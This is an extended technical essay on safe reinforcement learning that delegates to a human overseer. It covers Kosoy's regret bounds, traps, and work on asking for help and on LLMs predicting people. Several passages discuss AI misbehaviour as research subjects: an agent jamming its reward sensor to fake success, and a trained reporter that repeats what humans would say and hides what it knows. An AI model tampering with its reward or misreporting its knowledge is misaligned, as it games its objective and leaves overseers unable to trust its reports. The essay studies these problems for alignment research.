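An agent that always delegated to a safe overseer would stay safe, but its regret might never shrink. In Kosoy's example, every action is harmless and the overseer picks at random, so the overseer is sane but useless to copy. Under hypothesis A, the pump's overseer fills the tank 74% of the time, and the program can learn to fill it 90% of the time. The theorem compares the agent with the best policy, so it guarantees that the agent eventually outperforms an overseer of this kind.

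### The rate, and what it costs

The designer chooses the threshold η and the block length T. A lower threshold makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis but increases the regret from learning and delegating. Longer blocks mean fewer policy changes, but each delegation then adds more regret.

To find the best compromise, set η = (1 − γ)^a and T = (1 − γ)^(−b), and ignore factors that don't depend on γ. The four terms then shrink as powers of 1 − γ, with exponents a, b, (1 − a − b)/2 and 1 − 2a − b. The smallest exponent determines how fast the bound falls. If all four are at least x, then a ≥ x, b ≥ x and 1 ≥ x + 2a + b ≥ 4x, so x can't exceed 1/4. Setting a = b = 1/4 reaches this limit, since it makes all four exponents equal 1/4.

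Corollary 1 gives the result with the other quantities restored. For a sufficiently long horizon, regret under *every* one of the N hypotheses is at most a constant times Ξ(1 − γ)^(1/4), where

Ξ = (N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + |A|) × (t̄ + 1))^(1/4).

The regret bound is weaker when there are many hypotheses or actions, when the overseer seldom takes the best action, or when mistakes take long to repair. The number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4).

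Without traps, total regret usually grows as the square root of the number of rounds, so regret on Kosoy's scale from 0 to 1 falls as (1 − γ)^(1/2). The table leaves out all other factors.

| Horizon (steps) | Regret with traps and delegation | Usual regret without traps | Delegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |

The agent loses 1,000 units of reward over the shorter horizon, compared with 100 if there were no traps, and a million over the longer one, compared with 10,000. To halve its normalised regret, it needs a horizon 16 times as long, rather than 4 times as long without traps. The omitted factors matter too. In the two-world example, Ξ is about 3.4 if ε = 0.9, even though the algorithm's actual regret is zero.

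Kosoy had this weaker bound in mind when conceding to Shah that modelling the overseer has a drawback, but denied that the prior caused it. The derivation supports this denial for the exponent, because the power 1/4 comes from balancing the threshold against the block length, and both belong to the rule for acting. The prior affects the bound through Ξ, mainly through N, which grows when the designer adds models of the overseer.

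Traps may not explain the whole gap either. If the agent never had to discard anything, η could be a fixed number and the ηN term would disappear. The remaining terms would balance at (1 − γ)^(1/3), which is still slower than the usual (1 − γ)^(1/2), so some of the loss seems to come from the method of proof. Kosoy proves no matching lower bound, so a better algorithm might achieve a faster rate.

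The approach is attractive in practice because it needs few delegations. Shah asked whether it adds any safety beyond having a human review every action, or only reduces the human effort such review takes. Kosoy answered that the current version more or less only reduces the effort, provided one imagines a rather conservative reviewer.

### Rewards that stop meaning what they should

So far the agent could trust its reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, studies agents that cannot. One example is an agent that prefers a state where a sensory error gives it the maximum reward, although the true reward is small. Similarly, the pump program might get its reward from a float in the tank. If it can make the float stick at "full", it gets a reward of 1 every round even when the tank is empty, which is more than the 0.9 it can get by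 pumping.

Shah doubted that traps deserved so much attention, because an AI system seemed far more likely to cause a catastrophe on purpose than by accident. Kosoy replied that most deliberate catastrophes also involve ignorance. A program that jams the float acts on purpose but has the wrong model of when its reward is reliable. Kosoy took the same view of hypotheses that predict well for a long time and then turn harmful.

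*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* calls a state *corrupt* if both the reward and the overseer become unreliable there. Each hypothesis also specifies which states are corrupt. Before the agent starts, the designer replaces the corrupt states in every hypothesis with an inescapable state that has zero reward. The hypotheses keep their weights, and the algorithm stays the same. Jamming the float is then a trap, like bursting the main. An overseer who never jams the float counts as sane, so the regret bound applies again.

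For instance, let D and E describe the same physics, except that a stuck float is a success under D and a corrupt state under E. No reading from the float can distinguish them, but the overseer's behaviour can. Under D, jamming the float is the best action, so a sane overseer would do it with probability greater than ε. With ε = 0.4, each delegation in which the overseer leaves the float alone multiplies the odds of D by less than 0.6. If D and E start out equally likely, the probability of D falls below a threshold of 0.05 after at most six such delegations.

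This changes the prior for the sake of safety. The rewritten version of E is deliberately wrong about what the agent would observe, predicting zeros where a stuck float would report ones. The error is harmless while the agent stays away from that state. But a designer who judged the program only by its reward would have no reason to make the change, and would get a higher score without it.

Kosoy called the modification "rather trivial", and it is as a procedure, but it presupposes hypotheses that mark the right states as corrupt. Shah agreed that an agent should not explore a state in which, say, someone's brain has been scrambled so that they give high rewards, but worried about having the right hypotheses. Kosoy granted that the model is extremely simplified, because real corruption comes in degrees and a real overseer avoids only most of it.

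### An agent built for one horizon

*Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025), an earlier version of the paper on irreversible dynamics, does not accept Kosoy's bound as a no-regret guarantee. It argues that the bound relates regret to the discount, not to the passage of time, and so does not imply that average regret per round goes to zero. Kosoy's η and T do depend on γ, and the 2019 paper states that the algorithm is not "anytime", meaning that the designer must adjust it to a particular horizon.

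Kosoy had already explained this in a discussion of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the essay that introduced the previous protocol. Kosoy's guarantee covers a family of policies, one for each horizon t. The chance of ruin p(t) shrinks as the horizon grows, so the loss p(t) × t can grow more slowly than t. Kosoy was answering a reader who argued that an agent with any chance of entering a trap must have regret that grows in proportion to time. That is true of a single fixed policy, which loses about pt over t rounds if its chance of ruin is p.

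If p(t) falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the horizon, an agent built for 10,000 rounds accepts a 10% chance of ruin and one built for 100 million accepts 1%. If the first agent runs for 100 million rounds instead, its chance of wrongly discarding the true hypothesis does not build up, because it can discard hypotheses only N − 1 times. But a 10% chance of ruin now puts an expected 10 million units of reward at stake instead of 1,000.

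When designers don't know the horizon, they commonly restart the algorithm with a horizon twice as long each time the old one runs out. This works if the environment has no traps. Here, though, the agent takes the greatest risk in the first and shortest phase, and restarting can't undo the damage if it falls into a trap. The designers therefore have to decide beforehand how long the agent will run.

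The two results seem to be in much the same position on this point, since the algorithm that Plaut and colleagues rely on also takes the number of rounds as an input, and their guarantee concerns what happens as that number increases. The objection then rests only on the difference between discounting the future and stopping after a fixed number of rounds. Kosoy considers this difference inessential and reports that the theorems work about the same either way.

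The finite list of hypotheses is a more serious limitation. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* observes that a Bayesian agent of this kind needs a prior that includes the true world, or something close to it, and a posterior it can feasibly compute. A finite list meets both requirements but is unrealistic in many settings. Kosoy also assumes finitely many states, while Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many.

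*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* extends the result to a countably infinite list of hypotheses, which the universal prior needs. Regret under each hypothesis still goes to zero as the horizon grows. One way to get this is to have the agent consider only the first N hypotheses and to let N grow slowly with the horizon. But if the true hypothesis is the thousandth on the list, an agent whose horizon is too short for N to reach 1,000 has a prior that omits the truth, and the theorem doesn't protect that agent from traps. Someone therefore has to choose the order of the list, which matters in the way that prior weights do.

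## What it costs to model the overseer

The overseer models in Kosoy's N hypotheses are an added cost of safety, and Kosoy's reply to Shah was that this cost is small. Set out step by step, the argument is:

1. An agent capable enough to cause or prevent a catastrophe needs sophisticated models of the world.
2. The world contains people, so those models include people.
3. An agent that already models people can model one more person, the overseer, with little extra difficulty.
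4. Therefore delegation does not require a substantially different prior from the one that capability requires.

The argument does not cover modest agents, such as a program that controls a pump. That program can do its job without knowing what people are like, so a model of the overseer would be entirely extra. For the agents Kosoy had in mind, the first two premises are hard to deny, and most of the disagreement is about what "little" means in the third.

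### The cost in bits

Description length gives the third premise a fairly exact form. Up to a small correction,

K(world, overseer) ≈ K(world) + K(overseer given world).

The last term is the length of the shortest program that produces the overseer's policy when given the description of the world. Kosoy claims this term is small.

If a hypothesis about the world already describes everyone alive, the program only has to pick out the overseer from about 8 billion people, which takes 33 bits. A coarser hypothesis might contain only general facts about how people behave. The last term must then also cover whatever distinguishes this overseer from other people, and it could be much larger.

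How much an extra 33 bits matters depends on the theorem. They barely raise the bound on a universal predictor's total error, because that bound grows in proportion to description length. But they divide the prior weight by about 8.6 billion, which weakens a worst-case regret bound that depends on that weight by the same factor.

Kosoy's theorem uses equal weights, which makes the effect easier to follow. If there are 10 possible worlds and any of 10 possible overseers could occur in each, modeling the overseer raises N from 10 to 100. The table shows how this changes several quantities when the designer chooses the threshold η and the block length T again for the longer list.

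| Quantity | Growth with N | Increase from N = 10 to N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial uncertainty | ln N | 2-fold |
| Bound on average regret | N^0.5 × (ln N)^0.25 | 3.8-fold |
| Bound on worst-case regret | N^1.5 × (ln N)^0.25 | 38-fold |
| Bound on worst-case delegations | N^1.5 × (ln N)^0.75 | 53-fold |

If η and T stayed the same, the delegation term in the average regret bound would only double, along with ln N. But the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, ηN, would rise tenfold, so the designer has to lower η, which makes the agent delegate even when its doubts are smaller. The worst-case bounds include the usual extra factor of N.

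The 38-fold increase matters because regret falls only as the fourth root of the horizon. The agent would need a horizon 2 million times as long to return the worst-case bound to its value with 10 hypotheses.

N does not rise if each world determines how the overseer behaves. For example, the overseer might be an engineer who knows the pump well and never uses the high setting in worlds where it would burst the main. Each world then has one overseer model, so the list still has 10 entries. The agent can also infer something about the pump from the overseer's choices, so modelling the overseer can leave it less to learn. In an intermediate case, each world might allow a cautious overseer and a bold one. N would then be 20, and the worst-case regret bound would roughly triple.

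These figures are only upper limits, and the bound counts every hypothesis, even when the differences between them don't matter. Ten overseer models that agree on which actions are safe and differ only in how often the overseer chooses each one make the list ten times as long, yet the agent may never have to tell them apart. Kosoy expects that other kinds of bounds are possible, such as one based on the number of states and actions, and modeling the overseer might increase such a bound much less.

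### Queries and computation

An overseer with a short description can still be hard to model, because the agent may have to ask it many questions or compute for a long time before it can predict an answer.

One overseer might look up the pump's setting in a private list made by tossing a coin for each of 1,000 possible gauge readings. The list takes about 1,000 bits to describe and 1,000 queries to learn, but almost no computation to use. Another overseer might use the high setting only when the largest prime factor of a 300-digit serial number ends in 7. That rule fits in a sentence, but an agent that knows it may have to compute for a very long time to apply it. Asking the overseer would be much quicker.

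Kosoy's third premise is mostly about how many bits it takes to model the overseer. As a claim about the number of queries, it is plausible when the agent's general knowledge is enough to predict what the overseer would do, and implausible when the overseer knows something the agent can't learn any other way. If the overseer is too complex for any hypothesis in the class to model, the theorem doesn't apply, however many queries the agent makes.

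How much computation it takes to model the overseer depends on the algorithm. Kosoy's algorithm checks every surviving hypothesis before each action, and a computer can check 100 about as easily as 10. But if an agent listed every program up to a certain length, each extra bit would double the number to check, and 33 extra bits would multiply it by 8.6 billion. A neural network avoids this because it doesn't keep a separate entry for each combination of world and overseer. The same parameters can help to predict both. This is probably the most favourable reading of Kosoy's argument.

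### Predicting people without knowing what they want

An agent that can predict the overseer perfectly still may not know what the overseer wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine this case, in which an agent knows both the environment and a person's policy with certainty. They treat the policy as the result of a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The agent has to work out both from the policy alone.

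For instance, a pump operator might use the high setting except when the pressure gauge is in the red. At least four accounts of this operator predict exactly the same behaviour:

- The operator wants a full tank and an intact main, and plans sensibly.
- The operator wants nothing and simply follows a routine.
- The operator wants only to perform this exact routine, and does so.
- The operator wants an empty tank and a burst main, and always chooses the worst possible action for getting them.

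An agent that adopted the last account and tried to help would burst the main. More observations of the operator cannot prevent this, since all the accounts predict the same behavior. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to an agent that cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever this agent does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible.

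The usual remedy is to prefer simpler explanations, but a simplicity prior doesn't help much here. Any account that explains the operator's behaviour must contain enough information to produce the policy. The accounts on which the operator follows a routine, or wants only to perform it, require little more than that, so they are within a few bits of the shortest possible. The perverse account negates both the wants and the planning in the sensible one, so it is almost exactly as long.

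"Almost" leaves some room for an objection. If the minus signs add 10 bits to the perverse account, the universal prior would strongly favour the sensible one. But the theorem only limits how much the two accounts can differ in complexity, and does not determine which is simpler.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is much longer than the shortest one. A full account of a person's biases would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and sometimes within one person. These arguments show that the sensible account is long, but not quite that it is longer than necessary, because human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that produces it might well be one that pursues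 human aims in a human way. Even then, an agent could run that program, keep the behaviour and discard the aims using only a few more bits, so the sensible account would be only slightly simpler.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable planning. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. An agent that only has to predict people can do without these assumptions, so in this respect safety can require more of a prior than capability does.

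Kosoy's theorem avoids the problem because the designer supplies the reward function, which is the same in every hypothesis, so the agent does not have to infer what the overseer wants. The theorem also assumes that the overseer is sane, which is a normative assumption in the sense above. This excludes the perverse account, under which the overseer always does the worst thing. It does not exclude an overseer who only follows a routine, since an overseer who wants nothing cannot make a mistake, but the known reward function handles that case. The third premise therefore holds if someone can write down the reward. If the agent must also learn the reward from the overseer, predicting the overseer is not enough.

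### When a cheap model of people is the problem

In Kosoy's argument, a simple model of the overseer is an advantage. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a case in which that simplicity causes the problem.

A developer uses answers supplied by people to train a system to watch video of recent events and answer questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. The developer hopes for an *honest reporter*, which works out what will happen and translates it into ordinary language. Training might instead produce a *human predictor*, which works out what will happen and then gives the answer a person would have written. The two give the same answer whenever people answer correctly. If somebody is secretly blackmailing Alice and the people supplying answers would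 miss it, only the honest reporter would mention the blackmail.

Both systems need the same model of the world, which Christiano supposes for illustration takes a trillion bits. The human predictor also needs a pointer to the place in that model where people write down their answers, perhaps 1,000 bits. The honest reporter instead needs rules that connect the world model to the meanings of words, perhaps 10,000 bits. A simplicity prior would favour the human predictor by a factor of 2^9,000, which no realistic amount of ambiguous data could reverse. Mistakes in the data make things worse, because the human predictor reproduces them, while the honest reporter's correct answers count as errors.

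The numbers are invented, but Kosoy's third premise explains the difference. A trillion-bit model of the world already contains people, so predicting one more of their answers adds almost nothing to its length. Christiano in effect accepts this premise and sees a danger in it.

Christiano's suggested repair changes how training counts bits. The developer trains a system with two outputs, one for honest answers and one for predicted human answers, and fixes both before filling in the part of the world model that describes people. The developer then requires the outputs to agree on a set of questions that people can be trusted to answer correctly. Very few possible models of people would meet this requirement, so it supplies about 10,000 bits of the description of people. The two outputs take 11,000 bits to specify and the requirement saves 10,000, so the total is a trillion plus 1,000 bits,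 the same as for the human predictor alone.

This only removes honesty's disadvantage. To create an advantage, Christiano adds a more careful labelling process that catches some human errors, and assumes that predicting this process takes 2,000 bits. Honesty then has an advantage of about 1,000 bits, under what the post calls a "somewhat-heroic set of assumptions". The repair also replaces some of the bits with computation, because training has to search for models of people that satisfy the requirement. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up that resulted from work with Christiano, identifies many problems with the proposal and patches some.

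*ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center's contest on getting AI systems to report what they know, also suggests that training could reward answers that are harder to predict. In one example, a security camera shows a diamond on its pedestal in two possible futures, but in one of them the diamond is gone. When asked whether the diamond is there, a system that simulates a human viewer says "yes" in both futures, while an honest one says "no" in the future where it is gone, so its answers are harder to predict. Answers can also vary for reasons unrelated to the truth. Still, the suggestion amounts to changing a prior for the sake of honesty, since the preference would not make the system more accurate on the original training questions.

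Kosoy's agent uses its model of the overseer only to decide which actions are safe, and it earns reward from the world, not from the overseer's approval. It therefore doesn't need an honest reporter as long as the overseer understands the situation. But if something has deceived the overseer, the overseer's willingness to act no longer shows that an action is safe. Kosoy's remedy of treating corrupt states as traps applies here, but to mark those states correctly, a hypothesis has to relate what is true to what the overseer believes, much as the honest reporter does. This part of the description might take thousands of bits even if pointing to the overseer takes 33.

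### Agreement on many objectives

Bits used to describe something are also different from bits exchanged in conversation. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much a group of people and AI systems must communicate before they roughly agree. Each of M objectives assigns a score between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world. The parties begin with different information and possibly different priors. They exchange messages until the expected scores of any two of them, with high probability, differ by at most a tolerance τ on every objective.

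Nayebi proves that in some cases, P parties with M objectives and a tolerance of τ must exchange at least on the order of M × P² × log(1/τ) bits, whatever method of communication they use. Ignoring a constant factor, this is about 27 bits for one objective, two parties and a tolerance of 1%, and about 66 million bits for 1,000 objectives and 100 parties at the same tolerance. The minimum applies even to perfectly rational parties with unlimited computing power, so a more capable agent can't avoid it.

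The minimum number of bits is higher for narrower classes of protocol. In one such class, each bit of a message may change the parties' beliefs only moderately, and the parties must first establish a common prior in a particular way. In some cases they then need at least on the order of M × P² × (Dν + log(1/τ)) bits, where D is the number of states and ν measures how far apart the priors are. With a million states and ν = 0.1, even two parties with a single objective need about 400,000 bits.

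Computation can be an even bigger problem. In the protocol that Nayebi analyses for parties with limited computing power, the upper bound on running time is exponential in the number of states. There is also a lower bound for protocols in which the parties estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. If two priors differ only by a small amount ν, the parties may need about 1/ν samples before they exchange any messages. Finding a disagreement about something with a probability of one in a million could therefore take about a million samples. This matters for safety because dangerous states are often rare.

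These results weaken the third premise, but they describe worst cases, and delegation is a much easier problem than most that Nayebi considers. It involves two parties and one known reward, for which the general limit is only a few dozen bits. The agent also doesn't need to share the overseer's opinions about every state, as long as it can tell which actions the overseer might take. If the agent can already infer from its world model most of what the overseer knows, there is little left to communicate.

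Nayebi likewise recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives, exploiting the task's structure, and concentrating on the states that matter most for safety. The overhead becomes serious if the overseer has to convey everything that people care about, and designers who think safety requires this will find Shah's position more convincing.

### How well models predict people

The third premise is partly empirical, and since 2025 several large studies have measured how well general-purpose language models predict human behaviour. None of them tests delegation, but they give some idea of how much information about people a model of the world already contains.

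The best known model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta, and trained it further on 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur reads a transcript of an experiment and gives a probability for each choice the participant might make next. The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing and scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, a penalty that is lower when the model gives more probability to what people did.

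| Test | Centaur | Llama without further training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with a new number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A penalty of 0.44 means that the model typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, and 0.58 means about 56%. So on familiar experiments, the unmodified Llama predicted choices nearly as well as models that psychologists had built for the purpose. This is good evidence for the second premise, since nobody had trained Llama specifically to predict experimental participants.

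The further training also took fairly little compute, about five days on one graphics processor, and added only 0.15% to the number of parameters. At 16 bits per new parameter, that is about 1.7 billion bits, which is far more than 33 bits but under 1% of the size of the compressed model underneath. The 1.7 billion figure is an upper limit on the information that the training added.

Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that it only ever performs one task, continuing a story about an experiment. These may be valid objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they matter less for delegation, because Kosoy's algorithm only needs probabilities for the overseer's actions, however a model arrives at them.

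*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicted people's next choices well but behaved unlike them when it had to generate a whole series of choices itself. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data, a specialised model did better at both predicting and generating choices, and Centaur kept following outdated rules much more often than people do. An agent that checks one action at a time against the overseer's real history relies on predicting the next choice, but one that imagines how the overseer would carry out a long plan has to generate the whole series.

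Other critics suspected that models like Centaur merely continue patterns in a participant's earlier choices. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tested this by removing parts of the transcripts from 27 experiments. Without the instructions, their models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When the researchers also substituted vague phrases for the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received, the models did worse than guessing. So the models seem to use the information that people use.

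The same study compared fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. With enough capacity for further training, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. But larger models were clearly better on eighteen experiments unlike those in the training data. On familiar experiments, all fourteen specially trained models beat the best general model without such training, while only three did so on the unfamiliar ones. This supports Kosoy fairly strongly, since general capability contributed most in new situations, where an overseer's judgement matters most. It also means a model can predict an overseer very well in routine work and much less well elsewhere.

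More capable models don't always predict people better. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses 25.9 million responses collected from 208,021 people to compare *base* models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions or reason correctly. Newer base models predicted people better than older ones. But the further training made predictions worse in almost every comparison, and the gap widened from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small and concern the models' outputs, so the models may still contain the information about people. Centaur shows that a different kind of further training can improve prediction.

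The evidence is weaker for Kosoy when the task is to predict a particular person, such as an overseer. In the same study by Binz and colleagues, giving the models a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details made almost no difference to how well they predicted that participant. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the model with the person on 164 new outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.629, these digital twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only demographic details and 0.734 for one given nothing about the person. The correlation between people and their twins averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographic details alone.

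Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) obtained better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and a November 2026 version of the paper updates them with Claude Opus 5.5. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and also gave them surveys. On held-out questions about their attitudes, the model matched people's answers 60.4% of the time from demographic details, 69.4% from the interview alone, and 72.8% from the interview and surveys together. People who took the same test again two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the interview and surveys together closed about two thirds of the gap between demographic details and people's own consistency. The interview transcripts averaged 6,491 words, or about 65,000 bits at roughly 10 bits a word, which is much more than a pointer but tiny compared with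 a trillion-bit model of the world.

But the interviews and surveys did not help predict people's choices in games with real money. The average error was 0.27 using demographic details and 0.29 using everything, compared with 0.21 for people's own repeated choices. Delegation depends on actions, so this result may be more relevant than the one for attitudes.

Average scores can also hide the most important failure. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality questionnaires, warns that a low average error does not in itself show that a model has captured an individual, because many models' predictions stay close to what is typical of the population. Suppose 20% of pump operators would use the high setting, but this overseer knows that the main is cracked and never does. A model of the typical operator would be right in most rounds, yet under Kosoy's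 rule the high setting would count as safe. The agent is protected only while it also keeps a hypothesis in which this overseer never uses that setting, and none of these studies measures how much weight a trained model would give that hypothesis.

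## Learning only what the overseer would do

Each of Kosoy's hypotheses pairs a description of the world with a policy for the overseer. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead study an agent that has no prior over worlds and assumes only that the overseer's policy belongs to a known class, which may be infinite. Realizability is then an assumption about one person's behaviour instead of the whole environment. If an agent like this can stay safe, safety does not depend on having the right prior over worlds.

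At each step the agent sees an input, such as the reading on a pressure gauge, and either acts or delegates to the overseer. When it delegates, it sees which action the overseer's fixed policy prescribes for that input. The agent gets no reward or other sign of how well it is doing, so it learns only from the overseer's actions. The overseer may be imperfect, and the agent aims to be nearly as safe as the overseer.

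### Total risk instead of average risk

The *payoff* of an action is the probability that it causes no catastrophe at that step, assuming none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs of all T steps gives the probability of surviving the whole run. If every payoff is 0.999, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Regret is the overseer's chance of survival minus the agent's, so if the overseer has a 99% chance and the agent has a 95% chance, the regret is 0.04.

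Regret in this sense has to go to zero as T grows. The usual goal of reducing average regret per step is not enough, because small risks at each step can still add up to almost certain catastrophe.

As in Kosoy's theorem, the designer has to choose the agent's settings for a particular horizon T. Plaut and colleagues suggest that restarting the agent with a doubled horizon would remove this need. That seems wrong for this goal, because a restart cannot undo the risks of the earlier phases.

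### Using answers from similar situations

An agent that delegates at one gauge reading learns nothing about the next reading unless something connects the two. In Kosoy's theory the hypotheses make this connection. Plaut, Zhu and Russell replace them with *local generalization*, the assumption that an action the overseer takes in a similar situation is nearly as good here. Each input is a point described by n numbers. Let o(x) be the overseer's action at input x, and μ(x, a) the payoff of action a there. For some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

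|μ(x, o(x)) − μ(x, o(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

If L = 0.5 and two inputs are 0.1 apart, reusing the overseer's answer to one input for the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.05.

Suppose the high setting bursts the main whenever the pressure is above 6 bar. An overseer who uses the high setting right up to 6 bar violates the assumption for every L, because the answer given at 5.99 bar would burst the main at 6.01 bar. An overseer who stops at 5 bar satisfies it with L = 1 per bar, because the agent would have to reuse an answer at a pressure more than 1 bar higher to burst the main. In this example, the assumption amounts to the overseer leaving a safety margin.

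The n numbers can be any encoding of the situation. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or the encoding, but it needs to measure how far an input is from certain earlier ones. An encoding that puts all inputs far apart satisfies the assumption trivially, but then every new input is unfamiliar and the agent has to keep delegating.

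### Why similarity is not enough

Even with local generalization, the problem cannot be solved for an unrestricted class of overseer policies. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that if an agent delegates on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the overseer would certainly avoid. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and the whole input sequence in advance.

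The proof constructs a bad case for two actions:

1. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. In each one, a coin toss decides which action is right, and the overseer always takes the right one.
2. Give the right action a payoff of 1. Let the payoff of the wrong action fall steadily from 1 at the edges of the section to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, which is as fast as local generalization allows.
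3. Both actions are perfectly safe at the edges, so the coin tosses can be independent, and delegating in one section reveals nothing about the others.
4. Choose f to be much larger than the number of delegations and much smaller than T. The agent then has to guess in most sections, and is wrong in about half of them.

The choice of f matters because narrower sections make each mistake less dangerous. With f = T and L = 1, even an agent that is always wrong has at least about a 61% chance of surviving. The proof therefore sets f near the square root of T times the number of delegations. The table shows the result for L = 1 and an agent that delegates T^(2/3) times at random.

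| Steps | Delegations | Sections | Agent's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100,000 | 32% |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 32 million | 2% |
| 1 trillion | 100 million | 10 billion | 0.0004% |

The agent goes from delegating on 1% of steps to 0.01%, and each mistake becomes less dangerous, but it makes so many mistakes that it is still doomed. This can happen because the overseer's policy can switch back and forth more often as T grows.

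### Two measures of how complicated a class is

Learning theory has two standard ways to limit this kind of complexity. The *VC dimension* of a class of two-action policies is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of actions. Threshold policies, which use the high setting below some cutoff pressure and the low setting above it, have VC dimension 1. They can produce either setting at any one pressure, but none can use low at one pressure and high at a greater one, such as low at 2 bar and high at 4 bar. Policies that use the high setting only within a single interval have VC dimension 2, because they can produce any combination on two readings but never high, low, high on three readings in increasing order.

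The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes an opponent can force the best possible learner to make when the opponent picks each input after seeing the learner's earlier predictions. Formally, it is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree of inputs in which every path of actions agrees with some policy in the class.

Suppose the gauge shows whole numbers from 1 to 7, which allows eight threshold policies. The opponent asks about 4 and declares the learner's prediction wrong, whatever it was, which leaves four policies. The opponent does the same with 2 or 6, which leaves two policies, and then with the reading that separates those two. The learner has made three mistakes, and the Littlestone dimension is 3. With a continuous gauge, the opponent can keep halving the remaining interval forever, so the Littlestone dimension of the threshold policies is infinite even though their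 VC dimension is 1.

A learner can make no more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension of its policy class if the class contains the right policy. It keeps every policy that fits the answers so far and predicts the action that, if correct, would leave the remaining policies with the highest dimension. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the same argument for longer outputs. At most one answer can leave the dimension unchanged, so every mistake lowers it by at least one.

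In ordinary online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic, average regret can go to zero against an unrestricted opponent exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. A finite VC dimension is enough if the opponent can only pick a *smooth* probability distribution for each input. A distribution is smooth if, for some fixed σ, it makes no set of inputs more than 1/σ times as likely as a uniform distribution would, so the opponent can't choose an exact midpoint as the input.

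### A weighted vote and a check for familiarity

Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that an agent can also avoid catastrophe under either of these conditions. Their algorithm works like this:

1. Replace the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it closely, and give each policy on the list a weight of 1.
2. At each step, delegate with a small fixed probability p. After such a delegation, reduce the weight of every policy that predicted the wrong action.
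3. On the other steps, draw a policy with probability proportional to its weight, and treat its action as a proposal.
4. Look through the inputs that earlier failed this familiarity check, and find the nearest one at which the overseer took the proposed action. If it is farther away than a radius r, or there is none, delegate. Otherwise take the proposed action.

Steps 2 and 3 are a version of Hedge, a standard algorithm for learning from many advisers. The equal starting weights act much like a uniform prior over the overseer's policies, so the approach does not avoid priors entirely. But the number of policies matters much less than it does in Kosoy's theorem. With N policies on the list, the expected number of wrong proposals exceeds that of the best policy by at most 2 ln N / p². Going from 10 policies to 100 only doubles this bound, while the same increase in hypotheses multiplies Kosoy's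 worst-case regret bound by about 38. The agent never permanently discards a policy, and step 4 limits the harm from a wrong proposal.

Suppose r is 0.2 bar and the vote proposes the high setting at 4.2 bar. If the agent earlier delegated at 4.1 bar and the overseer used the high setting, the agent may use it too. At 5.5 bar, the agent has to delegate if the overseer has not used the high setting in any earlier delegation above 4.9 bar. A wrong proposal that passes the check therefore adds at most L × r to the risk.

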